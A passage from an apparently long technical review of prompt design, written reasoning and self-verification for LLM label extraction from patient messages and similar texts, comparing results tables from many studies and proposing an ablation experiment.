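| Llama 1B | 22.50 → 20.84 | 35.69 → 30.16 | 5.60 → 4.77 | 65.97 → 39.33 |
| Llama 3B | 19.92 → 38.53 | 63.78 → 40.85 | 8.82 → 40.90 | 71.52 → 65.60 |
| Llama 8B | 0.00 → 53.44 | 0.00 → 52.26 | 28.19 → 58.98 | 87.45 → 74.12 |
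| Llama 70B | 57.87 → 69.16 | 72.92 → 68.67 | 58.63 → 84.52 | 90.03 → 84.89 |

Span precision rose steeply at 3B, 8B and 70B while Span recall fell. At 1B both fell. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of predictions per reference label. For Codes, this ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.1 at 3B and from 1.26 to 0.99 at 70B. For Spans it is only approximate, because one quotation can match several passages and one passage can match several quotations, but the change is too large to be an artefact. The 3B model went from about eight quotations per reference passage with the baseline prompt to 1.6 with the new one. Llama 1B still produced about eight with the new prompt, down from about 12.

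Much of the improvement came from models predicting less, so the new prompt's effect can be compared to filtering the baseline predictions. On Codes, the prompt changed the 70B model's totals as much as a filter that kept 94% of the correct predictions and 58% of the wrong ones. For the 3B model, the equivalent filter would keep 64% of the correct predictions and 25% of the wrong ones. F1 would rise despite the loss of more than a third of the correct Codes, because the baseline prompt had produced about 2.6 wrong Codes for every correct one.

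These are net figures, since a prompt can also turn a wrong label into a right one. They don't show that the models checked anything, because either of two changes to the prompt could reduce the number of records on its own. First, the new prompt allows an empty list, while the baseline prompt instructs the model to extract multiple pairs from the current sentence and its output pattern doesn't allow for a sentence with none. Second, the direction rule gives a model a reason not to list both the patient and the provider version of a Code.

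A hospital may not always want this tradeoff, because Llama 70B found fewer of the reference Codes with the new prompt than with the old one. If the hospital uses the records to find patients who have run out of medicine, a missed request is worse than a false alarm.

### Did the models write out any checks?

The model probably did not write out its verification steps before giving the JSON. The baseline prompt includes the instruction to give the result "without any explanation and reasoning". The new prompt does not forbid an explanation, but its output format has no place for one. Fodeh and colleagues describe the verification routine as "internal" and say that a program can read the output without any clean-up, which text before the JSON would usually make necessary. The paper does not report output lengths, which would show whether the model wrote the steps out.

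If the models wrote only the records, they had no draft to check or revise. Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 instruction models do not generate hidden reasoning text before the visible answer, so any checking would have to happen in the computation that selects each token. The order of the fields makes this even harder, because the model writes the Code and Sub-code before it copies out the quotation, such as "I need my prescription sent to the pharmacy".

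The instructions could still affect the answer. A line such as "All Spans are exact and present in message" describes a good record, and a model trained to follow instructions may copy text more accurately when the prompt includes it. That would be useful, but it would show that repeating a rule helps, not that a model can find errors in its own work.

### Which module did the work?

*STaR-DRO* does not test the effect of adding or removing an individual module. Its ablations, which are experiments that change one component at a time, concern the training method. The fine-tuning experiments again compare the two prompts as wholes.

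A breakdown of Llama 3B's errors comes closest to evidence on individual modules. The model often confused `PartnershipPatient` with `PartnershipProvider` under the baseline prompt, and did so much less under the new one. Fodeh and colleagues attribute this improvement to the direction rule. That is plausible, because the two labels differ mainly in who is speaking and the baseline's instructions never mention the flag. But Step 1 of the routine and one of the label rules also tell the model to use the flag, so three modules overlap even here.

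For Spans, the paper credits the instructions on exact copying and on checking where a passage begins and ends. The exact-copying rule appears in at least four places in the new prompt: the critical rules, the routine, the output format and the gate. Removing the gate would leave the other three. Better copying might not raise the score, because the scoring already allows for small alterations, but going from eight quotations per reference passage to 1.6 would have a strong effect.

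Fodeh and colleagues designed the modules to work together. They say the tags give the checks a clear block of rules to use, the label rules apply when the routine breaks a message into phrases, and the direction rule narrows the choice of Codes before the format restricts the Sub-codes. The gate comes last and checks everything before it. They consider the results consistent with the modules addressing different kinds of failure.

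The account is reasonable, and a gate might well have no effect on its own but some effect in combination with other modules. But a single comparison of whole prompts can't distinguish this from the possibility that two or three modules produced the entire effect. The baseline also includes a small verification step with a loop, since it tells the model to confirm that the Sub-code belongs to the Code and to reconsider both if it does not.

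*TAB-PO* applies the same six modules to two other datasets: PV-Miner, which also consists of clinical communication, and SciERC, which requires models to extract entities and their relations from scientific text. Without examples or training, the new prompt beat a baseline on nearly every combination of model and measure for PV-Miner and on all of them for SciERC. The benefit is therefore less likely to depend on features specific to EPPC Miner. Because the comparison is again between complete prompts, we can't tell from it whether the checks contribute.

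### An experiment that would isolate the checks

Separating the two checking modules from the rest would require five prompts and no training. All five would share a core consisting of the tagged layout, the label rules, the direction rule, a valid output format and the first three steps of the routine. The core would keep every requirement, such as exact quotation, but drop the instructions to verify, reject or loop back, which now appear in several blocks.

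| Prompt | Addition to the core | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Core | None | How well do the other modules do alone? |
| Cross-check | Step 4 with its loop-back | Does the verification routine help? |
| Gate | The six-item checklist | Does the gate help? |
| Both | Step 4 and the checklist | Do the two work better together? |
| Repeated rules | The checklist's content, worded as plain rules of the same length | Does checking add anything to repetition? |

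If the modules work jointly, the gain from having both should exceed the sum of their separate gains. The repeated-rules prompt is the most important control, because every item in the gate restates a requirement. If "every quotation must be exact" works as well as "verify that every quotation is exact", the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the instruction to verify.

Each prompt should run in two versions, one in which the model outputs only the record and one in which it writes its working first. The loop-back has a real chance to work only in the second. Another variation would move the gate from before the patient's message, where the printed prompt has it, to after it. The core should also have a version that limits the number of records per sentence. Llama 3B might gain as much from a limit of two as from an elaborate verification routine.

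Besides the three F1 scores, the experimenters should count each prompt's unreadable outputs, labels not on the list, invalid pairs, altered quotations and records per sentence, and measure how often a whole record is correct. They should then run a program validator on all the outputs and score them again. If the gate's advantage disappeared after validation, the gate would only have been preventing errors that code can catch. Any remaining advantage would suggest better judgement about meaning.

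The size of the test set matters because the effects could be small. Suppose a gate changes whether the model finds the right label in 10% of about 2,700 cases. The 95% margin of error on the net change in recall would then be about 1.2 percentage points, and wider in practice because sentences from the same message are not independent. EPPC Miner is large enough to detect a gain of four or five points, which is about what the whole prompt adds on labels. If the gate accounts for only one of those points, detecting its effect would take several times as many messages.

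## Experiments on reasoning before the label is given

The prompts in *STaR-DRO* left the models little room to write out their reasoning, so its results can't show whether written reasoning would have improved the labels. Other researchers have tested this by giving a model the same task with and without reasoning. To get the reasoning, they either add a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt or turn on a thinking mode, a built-in setting that makes newer models write out reasoning before the answer.

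Models sometimes reason even in the "off" condition. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), subtitled "LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To", tests for this in six models, including Qwen3 models with 4, 32 and 235 billion parameters. If a model reasons when it should answer directly, the comparison understates the effect of reasoning, whether good or bad.

### One label per text

In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared direct answers with six kinds of written reasoning on five classification datasets. The models sorted news items into four topics (AG News), questions into six types by the answer they call for (TREC-QC), sentences into positive and negative (SST-2), and tweets into ironic or not (SemEval 2018) and sarcastic or not (iSarcasmEval). The test sets range from 500 to 7,600 texts. Each model ran each test five times with no examples in the prompt and had to finish with one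 label from a list.

The table gives macro F1 for the three small open models, first for direct answers and then with "Let's think step by step" added. Macro F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.3 → 77.9 | 80.9 → 81.5 | 78.3 → 83.9 |
| TREC-QC | 67.4 → 61.5 | 82.9 → 71.5 | 81.8 → 76.0 |
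| SST-2 | 91.0 → 91.1 | 91.2 → 90.9 | 92.9 → 90.6 |
| SemEval 2018 | 40.4 → 60.1 | 70.2 → 62.0 | 44.0 → 66.1 |
| iSarcasmEval | 28.6 → 47.3 | 62.1 → 52.2 | 32.0 → 53.0 |

The standard deviation between runs was mostly below one point and never above 2.5, so randomness in generation can't explain the large changes. The standard deviation doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of texts, which adds a margin of about 3.5 points to an accuracy near 80% on the 500 TREC-QC questions.

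The gains of about 20 points on irony and sarcasm are weaker evidence for reasoning than they appear, because they start from very poor scores. Answering directly, Gemma was right on only 29% of the iSarcasmEval tweets and Qwen on 32%, where random guessing would get half right. They must have strongly favoured the wrong label or often given no usable label. With reasoning, their accuracy rose to 50% and 59%, while Llama's fell from 78% to 56%. All three models ended up not far from chance, so the apparent benefit of reasoning depended mainly on how bad the direct answers were.

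TREC-QC is probably the closest of the five to labelling patient messages, because the label depends on what the writer is asking for. Reasoning lowered macro F1 there by 6 to 11 points for all three models. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 6 points, which suggests that performance dropped most on the rarer question types.

More elaborate reasoning methods gave mixed results. Taking a vote among several independent chains of reasoning brought Llama's score on TREC-QC back to 82.9 and raised Gemma's to 70.5, above its direct score. A tree search, in which the model develops and scores several branches of reasoning, cut Gemma's score to 32.4. Guo and colleagues found that such methods often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct answers.

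Qwen3 8B was the only small model they also tested with long reasoning, for which they raised the output limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens. They describe the benefit as marginal, a rise in average accuracy from 80.44% to 80.70%. However, their results table lists 80.44% as the average for voting. The average for direct answers is 66.4%, so long reasoning gained about 14 points over direct answers, mostly on irony and sarcasm. On TREC-QC, it raised accuracy from 80.2% to 87.1%, whereas short reasoning had lowered it to 78.9%.

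Qwen may have been reasoning even in the direct-answer condition, though, which was supposed to involve no reasoning. On SST-2 and SemEval 2018, its direct answers used more tokens than a strategy that writes several fragments of reasoning and combines the results.

Large models lost less from reasoning. Across five large models and five datasets, the step-by-step instruction changed macro F1 by an average of half a point, and most of the gain came from one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On TREC-QC the changes ranged from −0.3 to +3.3 points, so only the small open models lost heavily there.

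*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard disease codes from a fixed list to German tumour diagnoses. Here too, thinking mode did not raise accuracy and often lowered it. It took over 100 times as long, between 7.9 and 37 seconds per question, so the researchers tried it on only 10% of the test data.

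### Coding political texts with a codebook

Political scientists label texts much as the Yale annotators do, using a codebook of definitions and examples. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, gave six open models four such tasks:

| Task | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a proposal in EU Council debates | 1,110 contributions | Five-point scale |
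| Impacts of climate change in European Parliament speeches | 1,037 sentences | Three linked two-way choices |
| Tone of news about the US economy | 420 article segments | Positive or negative |
| Topic of New Zealand parliamentary speeches | 4,165 speeches | Eight topics |

The chain-of-thought prompt ended with an added passage that starts "I'll think through this step by step". Both this prompt and the standard one included examples and an instruction to answer in JSON.

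The average effect across models was close to zero, but individual results varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.64 on the climate sentences, while DeepSeek R1 70B's fell from 0.71 to 0.47 on economic news. GPT OSS 20B got worse on the approval scale. The topic task, which is most like choosing among nine Codes, showed no consistent change.

McLaren and colleagues ran each condition once and report no confidence intervals. With 420 news segments, the 95% margin on a score near 0.71 is roughly four points either way, so the selection of texts is unlikely to explain a 24-point drop. Llama's gain is less certain because only about 112 of the climate sentences mention environmental impacts, and two of the three choices apply only to those sentences. The last applies to about 45.

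Qwen 3, GPT OSS and DeepSeek R1 reason before they answer even without the added chain-of-thought passage. With it, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 wrote much less, so DeepSeek's drop in performance on economic news could be a result of shorter reasoning. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 give a cleaner comparison, but the versions in this test had 27 to 72 billion parameters. McLaren and colleagues also tested smaller versions of several models, down to 270 million parameters, but only with the standard prompt, so their results don't show how the effect of reasoning changes with size.

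### Filling in a whole record

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Knowledge Graph Construction*, tested Qwen3-8B with and without thinking mode. The model read biographical texts about historical figures from Hunan, China, and filled in a JSON record with 14 fields, including birth date, achievements and family relationships. It scored 73.6 out of 100 without thinking and 71.7 with it. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it scored 89.4 without thinking and 85.1 with it.

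Thinking also lowered the score at all four intermediate training stages that Hao and colleagues tested. But the test set has only 30 samples, and they give no measure of uncertainty. If an unreadable record scores zero, one would lower the average by about 2.5 points, more than the gap before training, and two would lower it by more than the gap after training. The paper doesn't report how many outputs were unreadable.

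The score is also a weak measure of exact copying, because the five fields that must match the reference exactly, such as name and birth date, make up only about a quarter of the total. The rest measures similarity in meaning. Hao and colleagues tried ten ways of weighting the fields and chose the one that best separated the stages of training.

### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

A grounding check has to decide whether the quoted words support the label. In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) studied a related judgement, in which a model decides whether several pieces of evidence together support a claim. They used 1,625 claims from four sources and removed necessary pieces from some of the evidence sets.

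They tried three prompts with GPT-4o, a large proprietary model. The basic prompt asks for a verdict based only on the evidence. The structured prompt tells the model to assess relevance, completeness and redundancy and explain briefly before choosing. The chain-of-thought prompt asks it to work out what the claim requires, what the evidence provides and what is missing. Each cell gives the results for the three prompts in that order.

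| Source of claims | Complete evidence accepted (%) | Incomplete evidence rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science facts) | 97.4, 88.2, 88.8 | 34.4, 62.9, 57.4 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 68.4, 49.8, 53.0 | 85.3, 96.8, 90.9 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 82.2, 79.4, 78.4 | 74.8, 87.4, 79.6 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 48.0, 44.6, 51.4 | 84.2, 90.8, 88.0 |

With either longer prompt, the model caught more of the incomplete evidence on every source. It also rejected more of the complete evidence, except with the chain-of-thought prompt on MuSiQue, where it accepted slightly more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model was overthinking. The small differences on MuSiQue could be due to chance, since each percentage there is based on 500 claims and has a margin of error of about three or four points.

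The middle column gives t, the true-accept rate, and subtracting the last column from 100 gives f, the false-accept rate. In the earlier filter example, F1 was 0.545 without a check. A checker with the EntailmentBank rates would raise it to 0.591 with the basic prompt and 0.604 with the structured one. With the WiCE rates, the basic prompt would barely raise F1, to 0.548, and the structured prompt would lower it to 0.453, which is worse than using no check.

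Besides asking for reasoning, the longer prompts explicitly mention missing information, which the basic prompt does not. A one-line instruction to reject incomplete evidence might have had the same effect. Smaller models may gain more from such an instruction. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B rejected only 18.8% of the incomplete evidence sets from EntailmentBank, but Cheng and colleagues did not test the longer prompts on that model.

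### Verifying a guess before solving the problem

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, put the check at the beginning. Their prompt gives the model a possible answer, which may be arbitrary, and tells it to verify that answer before working out its own. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The method works as follows:

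1. The prompt states the problem and suggests that the answer is 1, while warning that this may be wrong.
2. The model tests the suggestion. If the ball costs $1.00, the bat costs $2.00 and the total is $3.00, so the suggestion is wrong.
3. To do this, the model has had to write down both conditions, the total and the difference in price.
4. It then solves the problem with both conditions in front of it, which makes it less likely to overlook the difference and answer 10 cents.

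The whole procedure takes one call. Wu and Yao compared it with ordinary step-by-step prompting, so both conditions include written reasoning. They suggested the answer 1 to the model for every problem in GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH500 (harder mathematics), and a random option for each question in GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The table shows accuracy with step-by-step prompting, followed by accuracy with verification first.

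| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 → 60.1 | 23.0 → 31.0 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.6 → 74.5 | 47.4 → 56.2 | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.1 → 80.2 | 42.2 → 48.6 | 31.4 → 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.0 → 87.2 | 59.8 → 65.6 | 30.8 → 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 → 88.6 | 45.6 → 52.6 | 27.1 → 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.9 → 95.8 | 75.6 → 78.8 | 42.4 → 44.9 |
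| Llama 3.3 70B | not reported | not reported | 43.4 → 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | not reported | not reported | 49.5 → 50.5 |

Accuracy rose in every comparison. On GSM8K, the smallest models gained the most points, but errors fell by a larger share in the larger models of each family. They fell by a third for Qwen2.5 1.5B and by about half for the 14B model. The GPQA-Diamond results are weaker evidence because the test has only 198 questions and the gains are two to nine more correct answers.

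Wu and Yao prove that verifying first cannot lower the chance of a right answer, but the proof assumes that checking is easier than solving and that the model respects every condition it has written down. In practice, the prompt sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones, more often in smaller models, such as those with 3 or 8 billion parameters. In one problem, the model correctly rejected the suggested answer but then misread a 150% increase in a house's value as an increase to 150% of the purchase price.

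The new prompt also made the models write 22% to 46% more tokens. No control condition had them write equally long reasoning without a suggested answer, so some of the gain could come from the extra length. Changing the suggested answer from 1 to 2025 made little difference. Suggesting the true answer raised accuracy substantially, which Wu and Yao take as a sign that models can verify answers well. This is weak evidence, because a model that accepted every suggestion would also have scored higher.

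These are mainly reasoning problems, and none of the tests asks a model to label a passage, so it is unknown whether the gains carry over to labeling. A wrong label from a short list can look plausible, so it may be harder to reject than 1, which is usually an absurd answer to an arithmetic problem. If the prompt suggested `InfoGive` for the flecainide request, the model might notice while checking the definition that the patient is asking for something, but it might also accept the label. The gains were also smallest on GPQA-Diamond, the only one of the three tests with a fixed set of options, although Wu and Yao attribute this to the knowledge it requires.

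Their closest test to structured prediction uses API-Bank, where a model reads a dialogue and writes a request to a software tool with the right function and arguments. A random suggestion makes little sense there, so the model first wrote its own request and then verified it in a second call. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 55.1% to 64.0% on the first level of the test and from 38.6% to 57.1% on the second. Ordinary self-correction, in which the second call also includes the earlier reasoning, reached 63.9% and 55.6%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from adding a second call, whichever prompt was used.

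### Exact work with characters

Thinking does not always help models with tasks that depend on exact characters, though it might help them copy evidence word for word by giving them room to compare the quotation with the source. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on such character-level tasks. Qwen3.6-27B was worse at identifying palindromes with thinking on. With four examples in the prompt, it was right on 95.2% of 800 strings with thinking off and 88.6% with thinking on. Gemma4-31B performed about the same in both modes on the tasks it had nearly mastered. DeepSeek-R1-32B improved on several tasks with thinking on, but its "off" setting changes only how the reasoning is recorded, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

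Character-level tasks are difficult because models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. Without thinking, models counted the letters correctly in 97.7% of English words that form a single token but only 46.2% of those split into six or more. With thinking, the figures were 100% and 75%. The averages with and without thinking cover different sets of models, so they only suggest that thinking helps with counting. *STaR-DRO*'s instruction to compare quotations character by character is hard to follow for the same reason.

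The task closest to copying a quotation asks for the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, and the best model got 6.75% exactly right. Most of the difficulty is probably in counting to the right position, so a schema should ask for the words of a quotation and let code find where they are. Larni and colleagues tested their smallest models, Qwen3.5 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, only with thinking turned off.

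### Why reasoning might fail to help

Labelling may not need intermediate steps. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative rarely requires this, which fits the small changes on SST-2. But unnecessary steps should not change the label, so this explanation does not account for the 6 to 11 points that small models lost on TREC-QC.

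A long answer can also break the output format or reach the token limit before the label appears. This happened in *OraclePhys* (2026), which trained a model to answer questions in JSON about the mechanics of structures. After training on direct answers, every response with thinking on reached the token limit without finishing. Further training fixed this, but thinking still made no significant difference on 150 test cases, with changes of +3.3 and −1.3 points in two types of question. Such failures cannot explain the palindrome result in *SyntaxBench* either, because all of Qwen3.6-27B's answers with thinking on and four examples could be parsed. They could explain part of the loss on TREC-QC, where Qwen3 8B did better with long reasoning and a higher token limit, but Guo and colleagues don't report how many answers lacked a label.

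Reasoning could also lead the model away from the text. Hao and colleagues say that Qwen3-8B, while thinking, added relationships from its own knowledge that were not in the source, but they don't count these errors. In *INTEGROUND*, by contrast, GPT-4o often accepted incomplete evidence, apparently because it filled the gaps from its own knowledge, but it did so less when the prompt asked for reasoning. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since GPT-4o is much larger than Qwen3-8B and its prompt told it to look for missing information.

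Finally, a model might choose a label immediately and use the reasoning to justify it. This can't fully explain the sarcasm results. Gemma's accuracy rose by 21 points and Llama's fell by 21, so reasoning changed at least a fifth of the labels, unless many of the direct answers were unreadable. The explanation remains possible for SST-2, where accuracy barely changed. None of these experiments tested it directly, which would mean recording the model's label before it reasons, replacing its reasoning with an argument for a different label, and checking whether the final answer changes.

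## Experiments on a separate self-check after extraction

A self-check run as a second call starts from a finished record, so researchers can compare the records before and after the check, count the deletions and changes, and often calculate the check's true-accept rate t and false-accept rate f.

### Finding omissions, quoting evidence and pruning

In *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023) designed a chain of model calls that later extraction work builds on. In their example, the model must list a patient's diagnoses from a clinical note.

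1. The model lists hypertension but misses a mass on the right adrenal gland.
2. A second prompt asks for anything missing. The model adds the adrenal mass, but also liver fibrosis.
3. A third prompt asks for a passage from the note to support each item. The passage for liver fibrosis shows that it had been ruled out.
4. A fourth prompt asks the model to prune the list in the light of this evidence, and the model deletes liver fibrosis.

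The chain can add items as well as delete them, so it avoids the main limit of a filter. Gero and colleagues tested it only on large closed models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), and small open models may not do as well.

The self-check raised F1 in all 15 combinations of model and task for which the paper prints scores. The largest gains were in listing the treatment groups in clinical trial abstracts, where GPT-4 rose from 0.419 to 0.530. The paper reports an average gain of 0.056, but the 15 printed gains average 0.035. The difference may come from a task without printed scores, deciding whether each medication is active or discontinued, on which the paper reports a gain of more than 0.3 for GPT-4.

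Gero and colleagues also ran parts of the chain separately on two tasks.

| Steps | Medication names, GPT-3.5: precision / recall / F1 | Diagnosis codes, GPT-4: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First extraction | 0.929 / 0.928 / 0.929 | 0.544 / 0.448 / 0.487 |
| With omissions step | 0.881 / 0.946 / 0.913 | 0.553 / 0.501 / 0.517 |
| With pruning | 0.949 / 0.916 / 0.932 | 0.557 / 0.451 / 0.504 |
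| Full chain | 0.942 / 0.928 / 0.935 | 0.558 / 0.498 / 0.533 |

The first list of medication names was nearly complete, and asking for more names added about three wrong ones for every right one. Pruning alone kept roughly 99% of the right names and 69% of the wrong ones, almost the same rates that Kumaran and colleagues measured for Gemma 3 27B on trivia. On diagnosis codes, GPT-4 initially missed more than half of the correct codes, and asking for omissions improved F1 more than pruning did.

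Gero and colleagues also combined the prompts for all the steps into one long prompt and made a single call. This did slightly worse than the plain extraction prompt, so the gains depended on making separate calls.

A human reviewer can also inspect the quoted evidence. For the trial abstracts, Gero and colleagues compared the quotations with passages that annotators had marked as describing interventions. The share that overlapped a marked passage was 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for GPT-3.5. Annotators had marked under 3.7% of the text, but the quotations averaged seven or eight words, so random ones could overlap a marked passage up to about 30% of the time, still far less often than the models' quotations did. However, any overlap counted, and the treatment groups are only some of the interventions, so a quotation could score well without supporting the item it came with.

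### Deleting names that fail a check

In the simplest self-check, the model answers a yes-or-no question about each prediction. *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (Wang, 2026) tested this on named entity recognition (NER), the task of finding names in a text and giving each a type, such as person or location. The model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token, so it needs the memory of a large model but roughly the computation of a small one.

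Wang selected 214 tweets, containing 390 names, that were difficult for a small model trained for the task. Gemma extracted the names using type definitions and 40 similar labelled tweets. For each extracted name, Wang then made a new call that included the tweet and the definition of the predicted type, asking Gemma whether the name was an entity of that type. If Gemma answered "no", the name was removed.

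Recall fell from 71.7% to 70.2%, while F1 stayed within 0.03 points of 67.72, so precision must have risen from about 64% to 65%. Of roughly 436 extracted names, the check deleted about 6 right ones and 12 wrong ones. It therefore kept 98% of the right names (t = 0.98) and 92% of the wrong ones (f = 0.92). A third of the deleted names were right, which is almost exactly the share at which deletions leave F1 unchanged.

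The check may have caught so few errors because its prompt included the definition but left out the 40 examples. In the first call, those examples had raised F1 by almost ten points, while the definitions had made hardly any difference. Gemma therefore had less useful information when it judged a name than when it extracted it.

*Mind Your Steps in Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (Shlyk, Montanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a tagging task in a system called FETA (First Extract, Tag Afterwards). In one example, where the task is to find chemicals, the first call correctly lists lysophosphatidic acid but also lists LPA1 and LPA3, which are proteins. The second call gives the model the passage and the three candidates, and the model copies out the passage, tagging each candidate with its type. Code then drops any candidate tagged as something other than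 a chemical. The model can therefore correct a mistake by choosing another type, such as "protein", without having to declare its first answer wrong.

The table shows F1 without and with the tagging step. A name had to match the reference exactly to count.

| Model | Diseases and chemicals | Chemicals | Genes and proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 (8B) | 62.3 → 65.0 | 65.5 → 67.9 | 75.3 → 77.8 |
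| Gemma 2 9B | 67.8 → 69.0 | 68.5 → 72.4 | 81.2 → 82.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.8 → 75.6 | 75.4 → 79.2 | 81.4 → 83.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.2 → 63.6 | 65.4 → 74.0 | 72.9 → 81.2 |

The self-check raised F1 in every case, including when Shlyk and colleagues added annotation guidelines to the first prompt. The two open models each gained about two points on average, despite their difference in size. GPT-4o mini gained over seven, probably because it had more wrong names to delete than the others. Its precision before the check was between 52% and 66%, compared with 70% to 86% for Gemma.

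The reported precision and recall figures combine the effects of the tagging step and the guidelines. For Gemma on chemicals, the two together raised precision from 70.1% to 79.0% and recall from 67.1% to 71.3%. The rise in recall must come mainly from the guidelines, since the tagging step can only delete candidates. On diseases and chemicals, Gemma's recall rose by eight points and its precision fell by one.

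### A critic for positive labels

Of these experiments, the one in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to labelling patient messages. GPT-4o labelled 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, discussed how new projects were doing. The codebook has six Codes, such as whether a project's mentors are engaged, and GPT-4o gave a yes or no and a short reason for each.

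One of the researchers then examined 60 positive labels per Code and found that between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the Code. Some emails did not meet the Code's definition. Others debated a criterion without applying it, for example by asking whether a rule was Apache policy. For the four Codes with the most errors, the team wrote a critic prompt that describes both mistakes. The critic, also GPT-4o, receives the email, the definition and the original reason, and may overturn a label only if no valid reason for it remains.

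The rates below follow from the counts in the sample of 60. The F1 scores are estimates for the full set of emails.

| Code | Precision of positive labels | t | f | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural alignment | 0.73 → 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.83 → 0.88 |
| Mentor engagement | 0.47 → 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Policy compliance | 0.80 → 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.83 → 0.87 |
| Technical and market | 0.53 → 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.69 |

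This critic only deletes labels, so recall after the check is t times what it was before. On mentor engagement, recall fell by a quarter, but F1 still rose by about 0.25 because more than half of the original labels were wrong.

These values of f are far lower than those for Gemma on the Nepali tweets or GPT-3.5 on medication names, but they are probably too optimistic. The team used the same sample to identify the types of error and to score the critic. The researcher who judged the labels could also see GPT-4o's reasons for them. Most importantly, the rule against counting mere debate emerged only after the first pass, so it was in the critic's prompt but not the original one. Adding it to the original prompt might have achieved part of the gain without a second call.

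### Compressed versions of an 8B model

*Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye, 2026) tested repeated checking on Llama 3.1 8B and ten quantised versions of it, which store the model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The model extracted themes and supporting quotations from 82 long interviews about privacy. A second prompt told it to remove anything the transcript did not support. A similar pair of prompts had it count the themes and then check the counts.

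On interviews with people who knew little about privacy, the reported F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.82 for the original model, from 0.55–0.61 to 0.74–0.79 for the 4-bit versions, and from 0.22–0.25 to 0.40–0.45 for the 2-bit versions. The paper does not report precision or recall.

These would be very large gains for a small open model, but there are good reasons to doubt them. According to the paper, the "after" condition included a new prompt design as well as the checks. The share of important keywords the model missed also fell (from 0.55 to 0.36 in one 2-bit version). The checks cannot explain this drop, because their prompts forbid adding anything.

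The reported hallucination rates also match in ways that separate measurements almost never would. The paper defines one rate for statements and another for keywords, yet the two are identical for all 11 models, both before and after checking. The gap in these rates between expert and non-expert interviews is exactly 0.20 for every model before checking and exactly 0.08 afterwards. Adeseye and colleagues also credit most of the improvement to checking the themes, but they infer this from the overall scores and did not run the system without that step.

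### Substance-use diagnoses in 919,783 notes

Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, describe checking the output of Llama 3.1 8B, which they ran on 919,783 notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to find diagnoses of substance use disorders in 11 categories. In an earlier trial on 923 labelled notes, asking the model for written reasoning raised its exact-match F1 from 0.82 to 0.86, although the team had designed the reasoning steps around errors it saw with the direct prompt.

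The full run produced 622,551 extractions, too many to label by hand. Keyword rules and a test of similarity to the note removed 14.59% of them. A larger open model, gpt-oss-20b, then judged extracted diagnoses that were missing from the visit's official diagnosis codes. It did this for 80,006 notes, and a clinical psychologist reviewed 100 of them. The study does not test a self-check, because the judge is a different model from the one that made the extractions.

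The study lacks complete human labels, but the psychologist and the judge agreed on about 88% of the reviewed extractions that had no matching code. Llama's exact-match F1 on the 100 notes was 0.80 by the judge's assessment and 0.775 by the psychologist's, so the judge was slightly lenient. The judge's estimate of 0.77 for all the notes it assessed is therefore probably a little high too.

The extractions were also better than the official codes at predicting which patients would attend specialist treatment over the next three months. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.80 for the extractions, 0.76 for the codes and 0.84 for both together. The extractions must therefore contain real information about patients, though this doesn't show which extractions are wrong.

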